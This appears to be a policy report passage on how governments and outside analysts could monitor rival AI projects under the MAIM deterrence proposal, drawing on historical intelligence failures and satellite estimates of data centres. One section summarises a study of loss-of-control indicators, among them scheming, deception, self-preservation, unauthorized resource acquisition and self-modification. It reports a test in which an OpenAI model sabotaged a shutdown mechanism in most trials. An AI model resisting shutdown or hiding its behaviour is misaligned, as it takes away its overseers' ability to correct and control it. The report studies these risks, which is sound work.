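### Arnold's observability problems

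Arnold argues that the MAIM proposal underestimates four problems of observation. One is its reliance on poor proxies for progress. It emphasizes computing power, chips and data centers, while progress may depend just as much on new algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning more from less data. His example is R1, the cheaply developed model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that surprised American policymakers in January 2025. He would have agencies track talent and energy as well. Hardware is still a better proxy than this example suggests, because developers often have to test new methods at a large scale, as Scher notes.

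A laboratory might also make a breakthrough and use it before foreign analysts understood what had happened. A government with an ambiguous report would have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking without it. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked once it seems close to superintelligence, and therefore considers striking first. Speed is less of a problem if a recursion takes months to years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. But a government can't respond until its agency recognizes the recursion, which could be well after it began.

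Development is also dispersed among many companies, each with several sites, so an agency that watches the three most famous companies may miss a fourth. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI-assisted verification will help in the far future, when AI development may need less centralization or computing power. Arnold replies that those tools don't exist yet and may arrive after a rival has passed the critical thresholds.

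Finally, espionage can provoke a rival. The access that lets a state monitor the rival's progress also lets it steal the rival's methods and catch up, and the rival may fear that the intruder is preparing an attack. The rival can respond with tighter secrecy or with disinformation that makes its progress look slower than it is, either of which would make later spying less reliable.

Hendrycks and Khoja are mostly right that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, but MAIM makes accuracy more important because a state may attack a rival's project based on what its spy agencies conclude. An agency that only advises on research budgets can do little harm by reporting that it doesn't know what a rival is doing. MAIM also gives developers a new reason to hide, because a foreign agency that learns how a data center gets its power also learns how to cut it off. The transparency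 measures that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend would help with all of these problems, but they require some cooperation from the rival.

### Signs that an AI system is escaping control

Intelligence agencies have kept lists of warning signs since the early Cold War, when they watched for troop movements and preparations to launch missiles. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a study from the Institute for Security and Technology, adapt the method to AI. They distinguish an indicator, which is a behavior to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that the behavior has occurred. Their seven indicators are:

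- scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to obey
- manipulation of users, operators or other AI systems
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resistance to shutdown or correction
- acquisition of resources without authorization
- goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that worked in training but is not the one its developers intended
- drift, a gradual loss of safe behavior after release

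The study's warning scale runs from level 0, with no sign of these behaviors, to level 5, where the means of control have failed. At level 1 the behaviors appear only in research, and at level 2 there may be isolated incidents in real use. Level 3 means a consistent pattern across deployments, and level 4 means widespread incidents with measurable harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level applies now, but they found examples of all seven behaviors. In one set of tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials.

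The scale measures the danger that an AI system will escape its operators, not the danger that a rival will win. A company that is far behind may have a misbehaving model, and a well-behaved model could give its owner a decisive lead. Drift is the indicator closest to MAIM's red line, because the study counts systems that modify their own architecture or training as a form of it. The evidence for that would be unlogged changes to a model or unexpected shifts in its weights. This evidence is mostly in the developer's own records, as are the odd network requests and missing reasoning that would point to other indicators.

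The study is written for developers and policymakers, who could arrange access to those records, whereas a foreign agency would have to steal them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also concede that control could fail in ways nobody has foreseen, that a system may already be in wide use by level 4, and that AI can act faster than people can respond. All of these problems are worse for a spy. If an AI system can hide its behavior from its developers, a spy reading their files probably won't see it either.

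### How often an alarm would be right

Even good intelligence collection can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose an agency watches 1,000 AI projects, of which 20 are dangerous, and flags 80 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the harmless ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the rates for AI. The agency would flag 16 dangerous projects and 98 harmless ones, so about 14 percent of the flagged projects would be dangerous. A government that sabotaged every flagged project would hit about six harmless projects for each dangerous one and still miss four dangerous projects.

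Changing one assumption at a time shows which matter most:

| Change to the example | Chance that a flagged project is dangerous | Dangerous projects missed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 14% | 4 of 20 |
| Collection flags 95% of dangerous projects | 16% | 1 of 20 |
| Collection flags 5% of harmless projects | 25% | 4 of 20 |
| Collection flags 1% of harmless projects | 62% | 4 of 20 |
| 0.5% of projects are dangerous | 4% | 1 of 5 |
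| 10% of projects are dangerous | 47% | 20 of 100 |

Reducing false alarms makes an agency's flags much more reliable, while detecting more of the dangerous projects helps only a little. Before the agency collects anything, the odds that a project is dangerous are 2 to 98. A flag multiplies those odds by 8, because the agency is eight times as likely to flag a dangerous project as a harmless one. Raising the detection rate from 80 percent to 100 percent would increase the multiplier only to 10, but cutting the false alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent would increase it to 80.

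A government may see sabotage as necessary because it fears missing one dangerous project more than it fears making many mistaken attacks. It might therefore tell its analysts to flag anything suspicious. If they caught 95 percent of dangerous projects but also flagged 30 percent of harmless ones, only 6 percent of the flagged projects would be dangerous. Flagging so broadly would make the government's sabotage less accurate.

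The share of projects that are dangerous matters as much as the quality of collection, and an agency can only guess at that share. An analyst who assumes the worst and puts it at 20 percent will conclude that a flagged project has a 67 percent chance of being dangerous. If the true share is 2 percent, the chance is actually 14 percent. An agency can raise the share among the projects it watches by choosing fewer, likelier targets, such as the few laboratories with enough chips for a large recursion. But it then has to check the same laboratories repeatedly. If each monthly check of a harmless laboratory has an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 72 percent.

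A second source helps if it is wrong about different projects. Suppose the agency acts only when two independent sources, each as accurate as the one in the example, both flag a project. About 57 percent of the projects it acts on would then be dangerous, though it would miss about 7 of the 20 dangerous ones instead of 4. Combining satellite images with electricity records would not give this benefit, because a large but harmless data center would look alarming in both. An intercepted research plan would be a better check on a satellite image, because the size of a data center would not make a harmless plan look dangerous.

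## When intelligence misjudged foreign weapons programs

Nobody has measured how often spy agencies misjudge AI projects, but the agencies have estimated foreign weapons programs since the 1940s, and declassified estimates and official inquiries show how some of those estimates turned out. These cases help explain why estimates go wrong, and some of the same causes would affect spying on AI. They can't show how often estimates go wrong, because governments hold inquiries after embarrassments and keep many successes secret.

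### The Soviet atomic bomb

At the end of the Second World War, Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build an atomic bomb. President Truman thought it would never build one, according to War on the Rocks. Professional analysts came closer: *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that in October 1946 analysts in what became the CIA expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over the next two years, their estimates became more precise but less accurate. By mid-1948 they thought mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 most probable, according to a declassified memorandum in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*.

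The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. American aircraft picked up the fallout within a week, and Truman announced the test on September 23. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* found that the CIA's estimators were badly cut off from scientific intelligence. Three days before Truman's announcement, they wrote a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

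Many of these analysts had worked on the Manhattan Project. They had hoped to follow Soviet research through published papers, but Soviet secrecy made that impossible, so they estimated Soviet progress from the supply of uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed almost no high-grade ore in the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain were buying up the ore elsewhere, and export controls covered the equipment for processing it. The analysts concluded that shortages would hold the Soviets back. But the Soviets were already mining poorer but usable deposits in the Urals, and Western agencies had no direct evidence of them.

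The analysts did have indirect evidence. In January 1947 they learned that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced three to five tons a year, and nobody needed that much calcium of such purity except to make uranium metal. Shipping manifests later showed carloads going to a known uranium plant. The analysts calculated that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and saw that this pointed to two large reactors. But they decided that a program of that size was impossible because the known ore reserves couldn't support it. Steury suggests that scientifically trained analysts trusted hard geological data over reports from spies.

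The analysts also based their timetable for the Soviet bomb on the American project. This was mirror-imaging, the assumption that a foreign government will proceed or reason as one's own would. But the Soviets had help from espionage, captured German scientists and American publications, and unlike the Americans, they knew from the start that a bomb could work.

### The Soviet biological program and India's tests

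The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but provided for no routine inspections, so each government had to judge the others' compliance mainly from its own intelligence. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its weapons program. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that also did real civilian research on vaccines and drugs. At its height the program employed tens of thousands of people.

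Western agencies did suspect that the Soviets had a biological weapons program. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible for years. The US government suspected a weapons accident, and in the 1980s it formally accused the Soviets of breaking the convention. But the agencies didn't learn of the program's size or Biopreparat's central part in it until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Satellites could photograph the institutes but couldn't show whether they were making vaccines or weapons, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax.

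When a government acts on what its satellites have seen, it can help the other side evade them later. In late 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in India's Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador showed Indian officials a photograph, and India held back, but it also learned what the satellites could see. Before the tests of May 11 and 13, 1998, Indian engineers worked largely at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual place by morning. American analysts expected no imminent test, and the US government learned of the first explosions from India's public announcement.

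The newly elected Bharatiya Janata Party had promised in its platform to make India a nuclear power. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led an inquiry for the CIA, found that American officials and analysts had assumed the party would behave as they would. He also found that the United States had too few human sources in India and too few analysts to study the satellite images. This mirror-imaging is probably his most important finding, because analysts who had taken the promise seriously would have watched Pokhran more closely. For MAIM, though, the lesson of 1995 is more troubling, because a government that warns a rival about the rival's AI project, or sabotages it, also reveals what it has been able to find out.

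### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American analysts made the opposite mistake. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. In a national estimate of August 1958, the analysts judged that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles ready by 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, after the first successful American spy satellites had photographed much of the country, they cut their estimate of operational launchers to between 10 and 25, though the true number was probably about four.

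The analysts had estimated what Soviet factories could build, but many readers took this as a forecast of what the Soviet government would build. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which would operate many of the missiles America built in response, argued for higher estimates of the Soviet force than the CIA did. John Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

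### Iraq before two wars

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and before 1991 IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared. They found nothing wrong, but they did not look elsewhere. American agencies knew that Iraq wanted a bomb and had followed some of its purchases of centrifuge parts, but they missed its main enrichment effort. That effort used calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the Manhattan Project had relied on and the United States had later given up as inefficient, and few analysts expected anyone to use them again.

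When the air war against Iraq began in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council made it accept inspectors with much wider powers, who eventually found more than 20 nuclear sites, according to Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen's summary of the *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which the US Air Force commissioned. A defector described the calutrons, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks hauling them away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The American-led coalition could bomb only the sites it knew about, even though it had controlled the sky and had had months to prepare.

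Iraq denied ever having had an offensive germ weapons program until inspectors traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could have used. It admitted to the program in July 1995. The inspectors withdrew in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them back for four years. American agencies, which had also used the inspections as cover for spying, lost their best source of information.

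In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated in a national estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. They thought Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear judgment. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb (2005) found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

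Much of the case for mobile germ laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who made up his story. American intelligence officers had almost no direct access to him. The nuclear case relied heavily on aluminum tubes that most CIA analysts thought were for centrifuges. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were better suited to artillery rockets, which is what they were for.

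By the time of the invasion, inspectors had found good reasons to doubt the estimate. They had returned to Iraq in November 2002. In under four months, the UN team for chemical and biological weapons and missiles carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites, including some that Western agencies had recommended. The team found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began destroying them, but it found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on March 7, 2003 that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program and that documents describing Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Niger were forgeries. Hans Blix, who led the UN team, was more cautious because Iraq still couldn't account for some of its old anthrax and nerve agent, and he wanted several more months for inspections.

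Inspectors and spies both failed before the first war, but the inspectors did much better before the second. The main change was in their powers. In the 1980s they checked declared material, while in 2003 they could go almost anywhere at short notice, using tips from the same intelligence agencies whose estimate they were undermining. This is good evidence that inspection with broad access can correct a mistaken intelligence estimate, but weaker evidence that countries would accept such inspection of AI. Iraq accepted it only after a military defeat and again under threat of invasion, and no one could put the United States or China in that position. Accurate inspection also failed to prevent the war. American leaders had decided that Iraq was hiding its weapons, and they took the inspectors' failure to find any as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well.

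### When agencies got it right

In October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba before most of the missiles were ready to fire. Analysts identified the missiles partly by using technical manuals from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who was spying for the United States and Britain. This evidence corrected a forecast from the previous month, when American analysts had judged it unlikely that the Soviets would put such missiles in Cuba.

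The agencies also did well against Libya and Iran. The CIA and British intelligence infiltrated the network through which the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology, and in October 2003 they used what they had learned to have a ship stopped that was carrying parts to Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear program that December, and inspectors confirmed what it had. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, which they had found before it began operating.

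Intelligence can also support an attack well. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, CIA director Ratcliffe (2026) credited his agency with a "flawless intelligence picture" for the American bombing of Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. A director's praise for his own agency is weaker evidence than an inquiry's findings. And IAEA inspectors had been visiting the bombed sites for years, so the planners didn't have to find them.

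In each of these cases the agencies were looking for large or unusual equipment, and in Cuba and Libya they also had people close to the programs. Under MAIM, they would have the harder task of judging how far a team of researchers has automated its own work.

### Causes that recur

The uranium and missile estimates were wrong in opposite directions for a similar reason. Analysts could measure a physical input better than they could learn a government's plans, so they used the input as a proxy for the plans. More data about the input would not necessarily have helped, since the uranium estimates grew worse as analysts refined them.

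Deception explains only part of these misjudgments. India and Biopreparat deliberately misled outsiders, but Steury rejects a former Soviet spymaster's suggestion that disinformation caused the uranium error. In 2002 Iraq had few weapons to hide, but it had lied so often that outsiders did not believe its true denials. Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he still had chemical weapons.

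Human sources are hard to judge. Pasechnik corrected fifteen years of underestimation, while Curveball helped persuade agencies of a threat that did not exist. A disaffected engineer at an AI company could be as informative as Pasechnik or as misleading as Curveball, and an agency with only one such source would have little to check the story against.

Agencies also tend to overcorrect. The Silberman-Robb commission found that, after missing so much in 1991, analysts were too ready to assume that Iraq was hiding weapons again. This habit produces mostly false alarms when real threats are rare.

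Accounts differ on how far political pressure distorted the Iraq estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry and the Silberman-Robb commission found no evidence that officials had made analysts change their judgments, though the commission thought the climate discouraged doubt. Paul Pillar, formerly the senior American intelligence analyst for the Middle East, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration used intelligence to defend a decision it had already made, and that analysts felt the pressure. On either account, an intelligence agency is poorly placed to restrain a leader who already wants to attack.

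### The DeepSeek surprise

The AI case most like these began in December 2024, when DeepSeek, which belongs to a hedge fund, released its V3 model. In January 2025 it released R1, which works through problems step by step before answering. According to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at a small fraction of the price. On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value.

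Meyer (2025) wrote in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that the Trump administration appeared as surprised as investors were. In Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025), Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" and said somebody had suggested to him that China might be lying. His doubt was strange for a senior overseer of American intelligence, since anyone could download the model and test it.

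Most of what the agencies knew beforehand is classified. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece, cites reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot by the fall of 2024. But senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said they had been surprised. The piece infers from this that the agencies had not warned them, which is plausible but not certain, since an agency may have written a warning that senior officials did not read.

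There were many public signs of DeepSeek's progress. Chinese media had profiled the company and its ambition to build AGI in 2023, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about its abilities. Institutional Investor pointed out that DeepSeek had published more than ten papers before January 2025. Similarly, Time magazine reported that two RAND researchers had worked out, mostly from old Soviet scientific journals, that the Soviets began atomic research about when the Americans did. In both cases, however, the people who pointed to the signs already knew which program had succeeded. An analyst in 2024 would have had to pick DeepSeek out of a large number of Chinese AI companies.

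One estimate given to the government turned out to be quite accurate. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan, quoted by The Washington Times, recalled that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, her team told senior officials that the company was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek appeared five months later. OpenAI hadn't expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese.

That mistake resembles the uranium error. Washington had restricted China's access to advanced chips, as it had once tried to keep uranium and equipment from the Soviets, and observers could easily conclude that the shortage would hold Chinese laboratories back. The Soviets had more uranium than the CIA thought and were better at using poor ore. DeepSeek used its chips efficiently and may also have had more of them than the restrictions allowed. A senior American official later alleged that it had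 tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek aids China's military and evaded export controls, US official says*. DeepSeek also had the advantage that Steury describes for the Soviets, because OpenAI had already shown that a reasoning model would work.

### What the agencies did next

American intelligence has paid more attention to Chinese AI since then. In Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025), Michael Ellis, the deputy director, said that by May 2025 the CIA's top priority was China, especially helping American companies keep their lead in technologies such as AI and chips. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended that agencies monitor foreign frontier AI projects, which researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed. In September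 2026, MeriTalk reported, Ellis said that the agency needed different targets because much of the relevant information was in the private sector. China responded angrily, CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reported, as the two countries' leaders were preparing to meet.

It is hard to tell whether this attention has improved the agencies' knowledge. No inquiry into DeepSeek like those into India's tests and Iraq's weapons seems to have been made public. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes eleven provisions on AI, which deal with matters such as the agencies' own use of AI, the security of American developers and the risks of exporting AI technology. None orders a review of how well the agencies cover foreign laboratories, though the committee did order such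 a review for China's programs in the space between the Earth and the Moon.

The closest thing to an official verdict on the estimate of China's lag came in November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. They cited a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. An American AI developer had been able to make that comparison because Zhipu had published its model's weights.

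### Products that anyone can test

AI companies publish and sell much of what they make, so Americans can test foreign models directly, which they could not do with Soviet bombs. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on a set of benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the frontier. That estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with the House committees' warning, because a developer can trail overall and be much closer to the frontier in hacking.

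Test results can still be misread. In an announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the center's first DeepSeek evaluation showed that "American AI dominates". A government that wants to believe this may pay too little attention to how fast the gap is closing.

A published model may also overstate what its developer could do alone. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported a joint warning by the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. A company that has caught up by copying American models may be unable to overtake them, which a superintelligence project would have to do.

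The greater danger is that the developer has more capable AI than its published model suggests. The gap could widen at the worst time, when a company begins an intelligence recursion, because it would have commercial reasons to keep the results to itself, besides any fear of sabotage. Soviet physicists stopped discussing their atomic work openly when the war began, and analysts who had planned to read their papers had to guess at their progress from the supply of ore.

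Agencies might also have less time to correct a mistake about AI. American analysts took about three years to abandon the missile gap, and Western agencies took about fifteen to understand Biopreparat. On Hendrycks and Khoja's timetable, an agency that misjudged an intelligence recursion might have only months to discover its error.

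## What analysts, journalists and insiders can verify on their own

People outside government also track AI projects, and unlike spies they can publish their evidence. Arms control specialists call it societal verification when citizens, insiders, journalists and independent researchers check a state's or company's conduct. Outside observers use satellite pictures, company filings and the models that developers release. They can show this evidence to anyone who doubts it, but they mostly see buildings and products. Insiders can disclose what they know from working on a project, which may include what the researchers are trying to do, but others often have to take their word for it.

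### Rotblat's duty to report

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944 and spent much of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he argued that inspectors and satellites would be enough to verify a treaty that left each side a few percent of its weapons, but not one that abolished them, because a state that hid even a few bombs could then blackmail everyone else. He therefore wanted every party to pass a law giving citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority, so that telling foreigners about a secret weapons program would no longer be treason.

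The idea dates from the 1950s. Rotblat credits Lewis Bohn and Seymour Melman with introducing it, and the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn worked it into a plan under which the United Nations would reward informants and give their families asylum. The physicist Leo Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, to be paid by the accused government. Rotblat worried that rewards would encourage false reports. He also saw that a government planning to cheat could discredit the system by flooding it with hoaxes, so he suggested ignoring anonymous reports, which would exclude many hoaxes but also the informants with the most to fear.

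In a 1958 poll in six countries, at least half of the respondents in each country said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. Overall, 84 percent of scientists and engineers said this, compared with 69 percent of everyone else. But respondents risked nothing by saying so to a pollster, and all six countries were democracies.

Rotblat expected reporting to work well for nuclear weapons because making them takes many specialists, any of whom might talk. Only a few people may understand a new AI training method, so fewer could report it. Rotblat's citizens would also be reporting breaches of a treaty. No treaty forbids an intelligence recursion, so an engineer who saw one begin would have to decide alone whether it was wrong and whom to tell.

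Rotblat defined societal verification as everything other than technical monitoring, but cheap technology has since blurred the line between the two. Bansak (2012) imagined whole populations helping to monitor a nuclear test ban with earthquake detectors on their phones, an idea the American arms control official Rose Gottemoeller had also raised. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a small group of analysts with access to commercial satellite images.

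### From a satellite picture to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group tracks large AI data centers. The group's analysts usually learn of a site from news reports, company announcements or other databases. When they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched pictures of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings like those they had already identified as Amazon's in Indiana.

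They then measure the cooling equipment. Using the specifications of hundreds of products, they worked out how much heat a cooling unit can remove, given its type and the number and size of its fans. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity. The rest is arithmetic:

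- IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × equipment overhead)

IT power is the power available to computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The equipment overhead allows for the memory, networking and other hardware that AI chips need. If a chip draws 1,000 watts and the other hardware raises this by a factor of 1.74, 100 megawatts of IT power can run about 57,000 chips. The analysts often have to guess a site's chips from what its owner has recently acquired. They express the result as the number of H100s that would have the same computing power.

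Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 100 megawatts means roughly 71 to 140. When its analysts compared their cooling model with other figures, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of those figures. But they had already used such figures to adjust the model, so this is a fairly easy test. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

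American sites are easier to check because their owners have to file documents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that pictures of that Memphis data center in September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. In the filing for its stock offering, SpaceX, whose AI business owns the site, put the first group of chips there at about 210 megawatts.

Few Chinese projects produce a document like that, so analysts studying them depend more on small visual clues. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the opening of a data center in Inner Mongolia partly from colored streaks on its cooling fans. A satellite can record different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving blade leaves a streak. In March 2026 the first building had water vapor above it, while a newer one had none and still had a crane over it. By May the newer building's fans were turning and cars were parked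 outside. Epoch AI estimated that by August the whole site had 170 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That was about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

By the latest count, Epoch AI covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 is the largest, with 1,246 megawatts and the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s. The ranking changes quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

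The missing sites are a bigger problem than the error range. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites it tracks are in the United States, and it can easily miss sites below 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious outside fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. A government that wanted to hide a project could copy that design or spread its chips over many small sites.

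Even when analysts can estimate a site's size, they may not know who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can rent many of these systems remotely, so a data center's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates the power of another site in Inner Mongolia at 221 megawatts but identifies ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as a possible user.

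Journalists can sometimes learn about AI projects from insiders. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that reports of DeepSeek's planned site of about one gigawatt came from people familiar with the project, not from the company. Outside evidence can then help test what insiders say. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* compares the technical claims in a leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, with company disclosures, research papers and supply-chain data.

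### What released models reveal

Independent tests of released models can correct a developer's own results. DeepSeek's figures put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the best American models. CAISI, whose tests included some it had not made public, found a gap of eight months. *How far behind are open models?* shows the same pattern in a comparison of models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed ones. The open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident.

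Other estimates vary with what the testers compare. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Its *Open-weight models* put the best downloadable models, many of which are Chinese, four months behind the best closed models overall in May 2026, and six to seven months behind in hacking that October. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that a new Chinese model had matched an American one within 93 days. Politicians can therefore cite three months or eight, depending on whether they want to alarm people or reassure them.

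Tests with secret questions are probably a better guide to a model's abilities than public ones, because developers can't train on the questions, but the results are harder for outsiders to check. Beijing has little reason to trust CAISI, an American agency, to judge Chinese models on questions it keeps secret. A neutral body could hold the questions and test both countries' models, though it would still see only what developers chose to submit or release.

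### Natanz and the missile silos

Two nuclear discoveries show how much outsiders can find and how much help they may get from governments. On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Arak and at Natanz, which it described as a plant for making nuclear fuel. That December, David Albright and Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published commercial satellite pictures of Natanz and concluded that the site was probably for enriching uranium with centrifuges.

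IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and found about 160 centrifuges in a pilot plant, beside underground halls meant for some 50,000. Under the rules Iran then followed, it didn't have to declare a new plant until six months before bringing in nuclear material. But the inspectors later established that Iran had secretly tested centrifuges with uranium at another site, which did break its safeguards agreement. Neither the exiles nor the satellite pictures could have proved that those tests took place.

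The public discovery of Natanz probably began with secret government intelligence. American intelligence was already following the site before Iranian exiles revealed it, and journalists have reported that Israel gave the exiles the information, though the group credits its own sources in Iran. The exiles and analysts made it much harder for Iran to hide the site and for other governments to ignore it.

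The analysts who found China's missile silos in 2021 relied less on governments. On June 30, the Washington Post reported that Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had found about 120 silos under construction near Yumen, in the Gansu desert. Eveleth knew that China had put large domes over silos at a training area, so he searched commercial satellite images of other deserts for similar domes. In July, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang, with room for about 110 silos. A researcher at a US Air Force institute reported a third field in August.

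US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, already knew about the buildup, and it responded to the second discovery by saying that the public had found what the command had been saying all along. But skeptics no longer had to take its word, because anyone could buy pictures of the same desert. The pictures still couldn't show how many silos held missiles, and Lewis thought China might move a small number of missiles among many silos to confuse an attacker. In late 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded more than 100 silos, but outsiders couldn't check that estimate from the pictures.

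AI analysts have a harder job because a large data center usually has a commercial explanation, whereas a grid of identical domes in the desert has few innocent ones.

### Protection for AI insiders

AI employees have often had reason to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing stock they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

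California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no other law. Employees can report to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to managers who can investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A data center technician would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations.

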